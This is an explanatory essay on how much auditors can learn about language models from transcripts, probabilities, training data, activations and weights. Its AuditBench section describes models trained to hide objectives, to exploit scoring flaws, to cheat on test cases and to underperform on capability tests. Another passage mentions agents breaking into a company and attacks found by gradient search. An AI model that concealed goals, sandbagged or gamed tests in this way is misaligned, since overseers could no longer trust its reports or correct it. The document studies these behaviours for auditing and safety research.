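Another model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, it had to identify Adam's mentor first. It had memorised wrong names for some of these questions, and it could have recalled those names without identifying the mentor. But when Du and colleagues removed information about the mentor from the activations, the model became less likely to give the memorised wrong name. The effect was smaller than on answers the model had to work out, but it shows that recall still depended partly on identifying the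 mentor.

The models were small and researchers had planted the errors in their training data, so large models may memorise text differently. The experiment still shows a limit of testing from outside. If a tester changed one digit of a memorised sum and the model then answered correctly, the tester would rightly conclude that the model had memorised its answer to the original sum. But the test would not show that the model had also calculated the correct answer to that original sum.

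A model can also acquire the two abilities in different orders. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to solve new ones. Its performance on the training examples can look the same before and after the change.

### Asking a model about its own activations

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it does addition was wrong, but this does not mean that every self-report from a model is invented. Conversation alone is a poor way to tell whether one is, because models are trained on many descriptions of introspection and can imitate them. Anthropic cited the limits of talking to a model as a reason to look inside, and noted that people don't know all the details of how their own brains work either.

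Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested self-reports by planting something for the model to report. The experiment went as follows:

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about a particular word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents the word.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
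3. Add the pattern to the activations while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought and identifies it, and reports it before mentioning the word.

The last condition matters because the added pattern makes the model more likely to write the word. A model that began "I am thinking about" might then write "bread" only because the pattern influenced its choice of the next word, even though it would seem to have looked inward. This explanation works less well when a model reports that something is there before naming it.

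With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injected pattern, it never reported one. Lindsey also injected the patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered with "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often. The model did much worse without the explanation about injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested introspection in just 2 of 50 trials.

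In a second experiment, Lindsey put an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. The text before the model's answer was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended partly on the model's earlier activations. The reason it gave was false, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

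Later work has made the first result look both more reliable and more limited. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues again found moderate rates of detection and no false alarms across many different prompts. The ability was strongest when the model was acting as an assistant, which suggests that it comes largely from the later stage of training that teaches this role. Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and found that they could often detect that something inside them had changed without being able to identify it. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple.

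### Several mechanisms in one model

Together, these studies show that one model can combine recall, heuristics and more general methods, sometimes in a single answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw the same conclusion from a wide range of research in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They reject the view that language models are only large-scale versions of Block's machine, which stores whole conversations, but they stress that a model keeps its simpler heuristics when it develops a more general method. They think the useful question is which mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, and they see little sense in asking which kind language models have in general.

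If they are right, a study of one task supports only limited conclusions about others. A hospital can learn very little about how Claude 3.5 Haiku would suggest a diagnosis from how it adds two numbers. Even within one task, the balance between mechanisms may change with the input, as it does for the chess network.

Researchers have examined few tasks in this way. Van Duijn and colleagues reviewed the evidence for five abilities that people attribute to language models and rated how much of it comes from behaviour, from reading activations and from interventions.

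| Ability | Behaviour | Reading activations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | extensive | growing | sparse |
| World models | growing | growing | growing |
| Tracking what others believe | extensive | sparse | sparse |
| Self-knowledge | growing | sparse | sparse |
| Consciousness | sparse | hardly any | sparse |

The ratings describe how much research exists, not whether it supports the ability. World models have the best evidence from interventions, but mostly from narrow settings such as board games. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that interventions require access to a model's weights, so most researchers can carry them out only on small models and narrow tasks. Developers of the largest models can study their own, as Anthropic did, but outsiders then struggle to repeat the work. Mahowald's study is useful partly because anyone with enough computing power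 can run the same experiment on an open model.

There is even less evidence for agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it use tools, store information and act over many steps. Van Duijn and colleagues list no evidence from interventions for any of the five abilities in agents studied while they interact with people, programs or other agents.

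## What kinds of access would answer the question?

If the clinic's booking assistant is an ordinary program, an investigator can read the code to tell whether it follows a fixed script or responds to context. If it is a language model, the code shows only how the clinic passes messages to and from the model, so the investigator also needs evidence from the training data or from inside the network.

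Suppose the investigator knows that the assistant works in one of the five ways, but any build may have more entries, states or rules than the small version described at the start. The table shows what each kind of access can rule out if the results are favourable. A training checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves partway through training.

| Access | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
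|---|---|---|
| Transcripts chosen by someone else | only builds that the chosen conversations contradict | how often the assistant fails |
| One's own queries | a fixed sequence; a lookup table that uses only the current message; any heuristic the investigator has thought of | larger finite-state machines, other heuristics, chance |
| Reset with randomness fixed | the same builds, without the doubt about chance; finite-state machines below a certain size | larger finite-state machines, other heuristics |
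| Output probabilities | no further build, but the same tests need fewer queries | as above |
| Written reasoning | none | all five |
| Surrounding code and hidden instructions | four of the five, if the assistant is an ordinary program; canned replies, if it uses a language model | how the language model works |
| Training data | a lookup table, for an answer that is not in the data | heuristics and calculation |
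| Reading activations | a calendar search, if the activations hold no information about the calendar | whether the model uses information it does hold |
| Internal interventions | a lookup table or heuristic that ignores the calendar, for the replies tested | other replies |
| Weights and training checkpoints | a lookup table too large for the weights | rules and small tables that fit |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort access into broader groups in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Output probabilities are a form of what they call grey-box access, which gives limited information about a system's inner workings. Code, training data and records of how a developer built and tested the system are "outside-the-box" access. These records are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the model, but they can settle questions that would otherwise take thousands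 of queries.

### Transcripts and queries

The Tuesday conversation is consistent with all five builds. A longer collection of conversations may rule some out, but its value as evidence depends on who chose the conversations.

Suppose the heuristics handle 60% of difficult requests correctly and the calendar search handles all of them correctly. An investigator sends 20 difficult requests and gets 20 correct replies. The calendar search was certain to produce that result, while the heuristics had a chance of 0.6²⁰, so the result favours the calendar search by about 27,000 to 1. Now suppose the clinic sent 50 such requests itself and published only 20 of the successes. The heuristics would get at least 20 out of 50 right more than 99% of the time, so the clinic could nearly always publish 20 successes with either method, and they would be almost worthless as evidence of which one it used.

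Investigators who can send their own queries can look for failures. If changing the second message from "Tuesday" to "Thursday" changes the reply, the system is not following a fixed sequence. If "Yes, please" gets one reply at the start of a conversation and a different one after an offer, the system is not a lookup table that uses only the current message. Adding entries to such a table would not help it pass, because it ignores earlier messages.

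Random replies can still make a fixed script look context-dependent. A lookup table might store two replies to "Yes, please" and pick one at random. It would then give different replies in two conversations half the time, even though its choice didn't depend on anything the patient had said before.

### Reset and the number of states

An investigator can remove this doubt by making the program repeat its random choices. Many programs generate these choices from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same choices. Suppose the investigator runs the program twice from the same state with the same seed, but changes an earlier message in the second run. If the program's reply to "Yes, please" differs between the runs, the difference can't be due to chance.

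Restarting the conversation may not reset the system. A new conversation clears the messages, but it doesn't cancel the ten o'clock appointment that the investigator booked in the last one. If the investigator then rewords the request and gets a different reply, they could attribute the change to the new wording when it happened only because the slot was already taken.

With a full reset, the investigator can also prove that the assistant has at least a certain number of states. Suppose they may book appointments in ten particular slots. Each slot can be free or taken, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. For each pattern, the investigator takes these steps:

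1. Reset the assistant and the calendar.
2. Book the slots that the pattern marks as taken.
3. Ask about all ten slots, always in the same order and the same words.

If the assistant reports every pattern correctly, the investigator gets 1,024 different series of answers. A deterministic machine would give the same answers after any two histories that left it in the same state, so the assistant must have reached at least 1,024 states. This rules out every smaller finite-state machine, including any version of Block's conversation tree with fewer than 1,024 branching points.

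The test can exclude a finite-state machine small enough for someone to have typed in every reply, but it can't exclude all finite-state machines. Each extra slot doubles the number of patterns to test, and a larger machine always remains possible. Even the calendar program is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine, because a computer's memory can hold only a finite number of patterns.

### What engineers gain from a state display

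Reset and a limit on the number of states also make conformance testing possible, but the limit is harder to get for a language model. A new conversation normally returns a model with frozen weights to the same starting point, unless the service stores memories between conversations. But suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text and can read 1,000 pieces at a time. It could receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different full-length texts and might reply differently to each. This figure gives a tester a limit, but it is far too large to be useful.

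Lee and Yannakakis also report that test sequences can still be reasonably short when the reset sometimes fails, but the known methods for constructing them rely on random choices and succeed only with high probability. For *p* inputs and *n* states, the length of these sequences is on the order of *pn*³ + *n*⁴ log *n*, compared with *pn*³ when the reset is reliable.

Engineers learn more from a status message, which reports the machine's current state without changing it. If the turnstile has a lamp that shows whether the bar is locked, the tester can check the lamp at the start and after each input.

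| Input | Response | Lamp afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | locked |
| push | locked | locked |
| coin | none | unlocked |
| coin | none | unlocked |
| push | free | locked |

These four inputs test everything a two-state turnstile can do, and the tester never has to reset it. The saving is greater for larger machines. A machine with ten states and 20 inputs has 200 transitions. For each transition, the tester needs one input, one reading and at most nine more inputs to reach the next transition, so about 2,200 steps are enough. The method without a status message needed roughly 20,000 steps, ignoring constant factors.

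If the status message itself might be faulty, Lee and Yannakakis have the tester request it twice in a row in each state. The second reply shows whether the first request changed the state.

Even with the lamp, a limit on states is still needed, because the turnstile with a hidden counter, which behaves normally for its first *N* inputs, would pass unless the lamp also showed the count. Unlike the lamp, a network's activations include all the numbers it computes, so nothing is hidden, but they don't come with labels such as "locked". A probe supplies labels, though only for facts that researchers thought to look for.

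### Output probabilities and written reasoning

Access to a language model's output probabilities mainly saves queries. In the earlier example, an investigator needed 200 conversations to show that an assistant offered "Dr Smith" more morning appointments than "Mr Smith", and the size of the difference remained uncertain. If the choice depends on whether the next word is "morning" or "afternoon", the investigator can read the probabilities of both words with one query for each title.

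The calculation is harder when the choice is spread over several words. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the text before it. A reply of three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. To find the probability that the system offers a morning appointment, the investigator would have to add up the probabilities of every reply that offers one. The probabilities also don't show how the system produced them, because a program could store a probability with each reply.

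Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is imperfect evidence because it may not match the process that produced the answer, as Casper and colleagues warned in 2024. Claude 3.5 Haiku later gave an example when it falsely described carrying the 1 in an addition. Any of the clinic's five programs could print "I have checked the calendar" before replying, whether or not it had. An investigator can still use written reasoning to form a hypothesis. Google DeepMind's researchers did this by reading Gemini's reasoning, then tested their hypothesis by rewording the shutdown instructions.

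### Finding canned replies in the code

A service built on a language model often contains other software, which may answer some messages itself. Suppose the clinic's code searches every message for "chest pain" and, if it finds those words, prints a fixed warning to call an ambulance without passing the message to the model. A tester who sent a hundred messages containing those words would get a hundred correct replies, and might conclude that the model was good at recognising emergencies. But if a patient wrote "my chest feels tight", the message would go to the model, which might offer a routine appointment instead of the warning.

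Casper and colleagues cite filters of this kind as an example of a component that auditors cannot study separately with black-box access. From outside, a tester sees only the combined behaviour of the filter and the model. Identical wording in every reply would suggest a canned answer, but a model that always picks the most probable next token might also repeat itself. The code shows whether the model produced the reply.

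Developers usually put hidden instructions before the user's message. If those instructions include the sentence "The clinic is closed on 24 December", the assistant can give the right answer about Christmas Eve without consulting a calendar. An investigator can find out whether the answer came from that sentence by removing it and asking again.

The code also shows whether the assistant can consult a database or search engine, which matters for any argument about how much it could have stored. Reading the code of an ordinary program may reveal errors in its author's account. Researchers found, for example, that an early version of ELIZA picked some templates by a calculation that Weizenbaum had described as random. The investigator needs to know, however, that the code is the version patients are using.

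### What training data can exclude

Access to the training data would show whether a model could have copied an answer. In the earlier example, a correct answer multiplied the odds in favour of calculation by 9 if the question was new, but left them unchanged if the question was in the training data.

An investigator who cannot check the data might think there is an even chance that it contains the question. The model that recalls answers 90% of familiar questions correctly and 10% of new ones, so it would have a 50% chance of answering this one correctly. The model that calculates has a 90% chance either way, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model calculates by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. With access to the data, the investigator would instead multiply the odds by 9 if the question was absent, or by 1 if it was present.

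If neither the question nor its answer appears in the training data, the model didn't copy that answer whole. Finding them there doesn't prove that it did, because it may have worked the answer out anyway. Du and colleagues' small models did some of both, calculating the correct digit of a sum and then replacing it with a memorised one.

Searching the training data for the question is difficult because the question may appear in other words or another language, and the search must cover all the data from the later stages of training as well as the initial training text. Finding no copy also does not rule out a heuristic, which a model can learn from thousands of similar questions.

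Casper and colleagues cite outside audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and abusive material developers had missed. They also point out that an auditor who knows how a developer collected its data can work out what to test. For example, if a model learned from the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor can look for that group's biases.

### Activations, interventions and weights

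Black-box testers can show that a patient's title affects the reply, but they can't prove that it never does without testing every case. In principle, reading activations offers a way round this. All the information that a language model uses to choose its next piece of text passes through each layer, so

next piece = *g*(activations at that layer),

apart from any random choice at the end. If two messages lead to identical activations at some layer, the rest of the network must treat them in the same way.

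Casper and colleagues apply this idea to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal, and no classifier can predict which from the model's activations, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't flatter users' politics than any number of unbiased replies. The argument is sound if the information is absent, but a failed classifier doesn't quite establish this, since a better one might succeed.

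The assistant may hold information that has no effect on its reply, so the investigator also needs to be able to change its activations. Suppose the activations represent Tuesday at 10:00 as taken, and the assistant offers 11:00. The investigator changes the activations to represent 10:00 as free and leaves the patient's message the same. If the assistant now offers 10:00, its reply depended on the stored booking, which rules out a lookup table that uses only the message.

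A heuristic could still explain the result. The assistant might follow the rule "if the requested time is taken, offer the next hour" without checking whether that hour is free. To test this, the investigator keeps 10:00 taken and marks 11:00 as taken too. An assistant following the heuristic would still offer 11:00, while one that searches the calendar would offer the next free time. As with the rats and the two-step task, the investigator has to think of the rival explanation before designing a test that excludes it.

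With a copy of the weights, an investigator can run as many queries and interventions as their computers allow. They can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if each number inside the network changed slightly. If the six-digit trigger were hidden in a neural network, gradients might show which digits were bringing the network closer to the unusual reply, much as a pause after each correct digit would. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of 2023, used inputs that researchers had found through gradient-guided search on models with openly available weights.

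Access to the weights also allows further training. Casper and colleagues describe how training on a few new examples can bring back harmful abilities that a developer had trained a model not to show. A model that refuses a request may therefore still have the ability to carry it out.

Training checkpoints show how a model's behaviour changed during training, so they can reveal grokking. Two checkpoints might both answer 98% of the training questions correctly, while the earlier one answers 5% of new questions correctly and the later one 97%. The investigator also needs the training data to know which questions are new.

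### Do investigators with more access find more?

Casper and colleagues argued that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much closer scrutiny than the black-box access that outside auditors of the leading models mostly had at the time. They also argued that auditors should always disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing it. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggested that auditors could work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit power stations, or run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the weights.

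*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. The same black-box method works on any kind of model, and this access carries fewer risks than stronger forms. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is only partly true. A reply to a query is real behaviour, whereas an explanation drawn from activations may be mistaken. However, a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

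Experiments in which researchers hide something in a model and ask others to find it can show how much access matters. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such "auditing games" from 2025. In the first, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who had not been told the objective searched for it with auditing tools, and three found it. In the second, by Taylor and colleagues, models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

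The hidden-objective game shows that skilled people can uncover something a model conceals. But with only four teams, a difference in results could come from the people as easily as from their access. Human teams also can't play twice, because they know the answer after the first game.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic or slipping flattery into its replies. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations, others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made four versions per behaviour.

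The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set the model's instructions. In most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Access | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
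| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text that the model continues as a plain document | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods, but they did well only when a second AI model wrote a varied set of inputs for them. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, they did no better than chat alone, partly because the investigator often failed to use them.

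White-box tools helped the investigator with some models and hindered it with others. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same training, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone on both kinds of model. Trying to make the models more honest did harm because they often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

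The results were poor partly because the investigator couldn't always interpret what a white-box tool found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only worked for the test cases. A tool that labels patterns in activations pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

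Sheshadri and colleagues rightly present these results as evidence about how well the tools work when an agent uses them. The results do not show that activations contain less information than replies. A more capable investigator, or a person with more time, might have followed up on the clue about programming problems.

The black-box tools require more control than the clinic's patients have, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let users remove the format of a conversation or write the start of the model's reply. The best of these tools reached 86.6% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. When those models continue a plain document, they may reproduce something like their training documents. If so, the tool works partly by recovering training data, and it would help less with a behaviour that arose by accident, since no training document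 would describe it.

No tool helped much on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The best improvement over chat alone was 2.1 percentage points.

The agent in AuditBench had to find out what a model does, such as praising Anthropic's staff. The clinic's investigator wants to know whether a behaviour comes from a memorised phrase, a simple rule or something more general, which the agent didn't have to find out. Black-box methods work best when the answer is itself a behaviour.

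### Who has which access now

Most people have only black-box access to the leading commercial models, and a developer can restrict even that. Anyone can study the weights of open models such as Llama, but the complete training data is seldom available.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, a category that includes large language models. It can request access to them from developers through a programming interface (API) or by other technical means, including source code. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

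Elsewhere, wider access depends mainly on what companies agree to. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes leading developers' commitment in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they secretly work against their developers, had argued for such access a day earlier in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), pointing out that evaluators had often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such late access could not have revealed the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

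Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The architecture matters for questions about mechanism, because tracing a calculation through a network requires knowing how its parts connect. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly.

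METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR lists the kinds of evidence that are missing, but readers can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

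OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. One of the four, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs. Black-box testers lack these kinds of access.

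Critics say that the programme falls short of the September promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Talking to staff would also help identify mechanisms, since the engineer who wrote a filter can quickly explain what it does.

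Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says that agreed rules limit its access, and calls its right to explain those limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

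## Does full access to the internals settle it?

Full access doesn't settle the question by itself. An investigator who can read and change every number inside a network still has to explain what those numbers do, and many explanations may fit. The method used to match an explanation to the network can also be so flexible that almost any explanation would pass. The network may hold information that it never uses, and even a complete record of every part may not show how the whole works.

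### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The function "exclusive or" takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, including these:

- (A and not B) or (B and not A), which lists the two pairs of inputs that give 1, much as a lookup table would
- (A or B) and not (A and B), which combines two more general conditions

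Both formulas give the same answer for all four pairs of inputs, so testing from outside can't show which one a system uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether looking inside can. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the function. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its possible circuits, the parts that might compute the function on their own.

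They found 85 circuits that still gave perfect answers without the rest of the network. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started with two algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when they intervened on those neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

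One reason for these large numbers is that an activation can take many values, while the result of a logical step can take only two. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, and its activation equals the number of them that are 1. If the investigator treats any activation above 0.5 as a 1, the neuron computes "A or B". With a cutoff of 1.5, it computes "A and B". Either reading may fit the whole network if the investigator interprets the other neurons to match.

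When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. The researchers also doubt that simplicity can determine which interpretation is correct, since an explanation that needs one more neuron than another is not obviously wrong.

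A good reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. The 159 matches involve only two algorithms, so most of them differ only in where they place the steps. An investigator can keep every explanation that fits and check whether they agree on the point at issue. If all of them make the clinic's replies depend on the stored bookings, it doesn't matter which is right. This approach works less well for telling a script from a calculation, because the remaining explanations may include both a table and a set of general conditions. That difference hardly matters with only four pairs of inputs but would matter with many more, although a complete table would then be less likely to fit in the network.

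### A translation that can prove too much

Researchers often start with an algorithm and check whether a network follows it. Consider the text "Anna and Ben are at the clinic. Ben gives the form to", which should continue with "Anna". A possible algorithm notes whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. The check has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on this text, but replace "second" with "first", the value it would have for "Carla and Dev are at the clinic. Carla gives the form to". The algorithm now answers "Ben".
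2. Run the network on both texts and translate its activations at one layer into new numbers, some of which are meant to represent the giver's position.
3. Copy those numbers from the text about Carla into the text about Anna, translate the result back into activations, and let the network finish.
4. See whether the network also answers "Ben".

Nobody knows the right translation in advance, so researchers train a program to find one that makes the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let that program learn very complicated translations, using this kind of task with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. For a model with 410 million weights, a flexible translation produced nearly perfect matches at every stage of training, including the start, when the weights were still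 random and the model couldn't do the task at all.

The translation itself produced the algorithm's answers. A network's activations normally differ for every input, so a sufficiently flexible translation can identify both texts from them. It can then act as a lookup table, inserting whatever activations lead to the answer the algorithm would give.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a perfect translation exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every possible output, the possible inputs must be countable, and the network must have enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps. The proof does not show that researchers could learn the translation from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

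Philosophers had already faced a similar problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes early theories on which a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be matched to the computation's states. Critics objected that this condition is too easy to meet. For example, someone could label the successive positions of the clinic's clock "waiting for a day", "waiting for a yes" and "booked", and the clock would then count as running the booking assistant. Requiring the match to hold under interventions excludes the clock, because moving its hands doesn't book an appointment. The results from Pythia show that this requirement is still too weak if any translation between the two sets of states is allowed.

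Restricting the translation to a simple form helps because it limits how much calculation the translation can hide. Researchers often allow only linear translations, in which each new number is a weighted sum of activations. With this restriction, the match in the Pythia model improved roughly as the model learned the task. But the restriction requires some reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information in this simple form. There is evidence that networks store some information in more complicated forms, which a linear translation could miss. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust the linear results but could not give a formal reason to.

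Even a linear translation can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another number in the model determines whether the next verb is "is" (below zero) or "are" (above zero). Suppose a researcher swaps the sum of these two numbers between sentences and spreads the change equally over the two numbers.

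| | Gender neuron | Verb number | Next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| The man's sentence with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The intervention seems to show that the subject's gender controls the verb, although nothing in the model connects them. *Parasite Features* reports that the usual search method found false features of this kind in real models, for both grammar and two-digit addition.

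In this example, a test from outside would expose the mistake, because changing "man" to "woman" in the text leaves the verb as "is". An explanation of the internals therefore has to agree with ordinary behaviour as well as with interventions. It should also hold for inputs that were not used to find the translation. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translation did badly when they tested it on names that were not in its training data. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions also does not establish where the network represents each value.

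### Information that is present but unused

The evidence for Othello-GPT's internal board was convincing because researchers edited the board as well as reading it. Reading alone supports much weaker conclusions. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on puzzles that described two routes through places with made-up names. The model had to choose the route with the better reward, and Sion tested whether its activations just before the answer contained information about the route it was about to reject.

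The original plan was to probe for the last place on the rejected route. But in all 300 trial puzzles, the text gave that place the smallest reward, so a probe could have found it just by comparing the rewards. Sion switched to the second place on the route, then ran into further problems.

| What the probe had to find | Probe | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Second place on the rejected route, in both puzzles of a pair | 2.0% | 19.5%, using a few features of the text and the model's choice |
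| The same, with an improved probe | 68.8% | 81.8%, by finding the second place on the chosen route and picking the other |
| Which branch of the rejected route leads to the reward | 52.1% | 50%, by guessing |

Sion fixed the method and the pass mark for the first test before seeing the results, and the probe clearly failed. The information could still have been there, because the probe turned out to be unable to identify even places named in the puzzle. The improved probe could identify these, but its score on the rejected route was hard to interpret because only two places were at the second step, so anything that revealed the chosen one also revealed the other.

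For the last test, Sion added a fork to the rejected route and created two versions of each puzzle, with the reward on a different branch in each. The activations for the two place names were identical in both versions, so a probe that relied only on them and the model's choice could be right in only one. The probe passed two checks on the chosen route, including one where it picked out the first place from twelve names 88.6% of the time. On the rejected route, it scored 52.1%, which could easily have been chance. The score rose to 70.3% in puzzles where the changed rules came before the place names, but this result was exploratory.

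Sion leaves open whether the model considers rejected routes. Another kind of probe might find more information about them, but that would not show that the information influenced the choice. Sion ran no internal interventions to test this. A researcher could do so by changing the activations so that the rejected route appeared to have the better reward, and seeing whether the model switched routes.

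A network may contain information that it doesn't use, and intervening on that information can test whether it does. If the choice switches as predicted, and unrelated changes of the same size have no such effect, the network probably uses the information. If the choice stays the same, the test is inconclusive, because the network may have another way to reach the same answer.

### Every transistor and no explanation

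Geiger and colleagues ask what would remain to be explained if scientists could record and change anything in a brain. Many writers have thought that nearly everything would, and Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this idea on a machine that people already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied common neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. They could record every transistor while the chip ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

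In one method, modelled on studies of brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Each transistor does a small job, such as part of an addition, that any program might need. Yet some were necessary for only one game, so a neuroscientist might have mistaken one of them for a Donkey Kong transistor. The methods found real patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

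The study shows only that these methods failed to produce an understanding of the 6502 from complete data. It doesn't rule out that other methods could, since engineers do understand the chip. They had the advantage of having designed it, though, and nobody designed the steps that a trained network follows.

The engineers have a description at a useful level. *Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, describes how the Soviet Union and its allies copied IBM's System/360 computers in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The copies ran IBM's programs, but some had very different internals. Someone who knew the IBM machine's instructions could have predicted what either the original or a copy would do with a program, while someone who knew only its circuits would have had to start again with the copies.

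Geiger and colleagues show in a small example how researchers can find such a level in a network. Their network has 13 neurons, including four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄. It checks whether *x*₁ equals *x*₂, whether *x*₃ equals *x*₄, and whether the two answers agree. Two of its neurons compute

max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁).

If the inputs are 0 or 1, both neurons are at 0 when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal, and one of them is at 1 otherwise. The output is the same whichever one it is. The explanation can therefore treat the pair as a single yes-or-no answer to whether the inputs differ, and it will still predict the effect of changing that answer.

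### What source code cannot reveal in general

Even reading a program's complete source code may not show what it will do. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose the clinic wants a checker that can tell whether any given booking program would ever cancel all the day's appointments. For any program *P*, we could write a booking assistant that first runs *P*, without giving it access to the calendar, and then cancels everything if *P* finishes. Checking whether this assistant would cancel the appointments would therefore tell us whether *P* finishes. No such checker can exist, because Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell whether any given program finishes.

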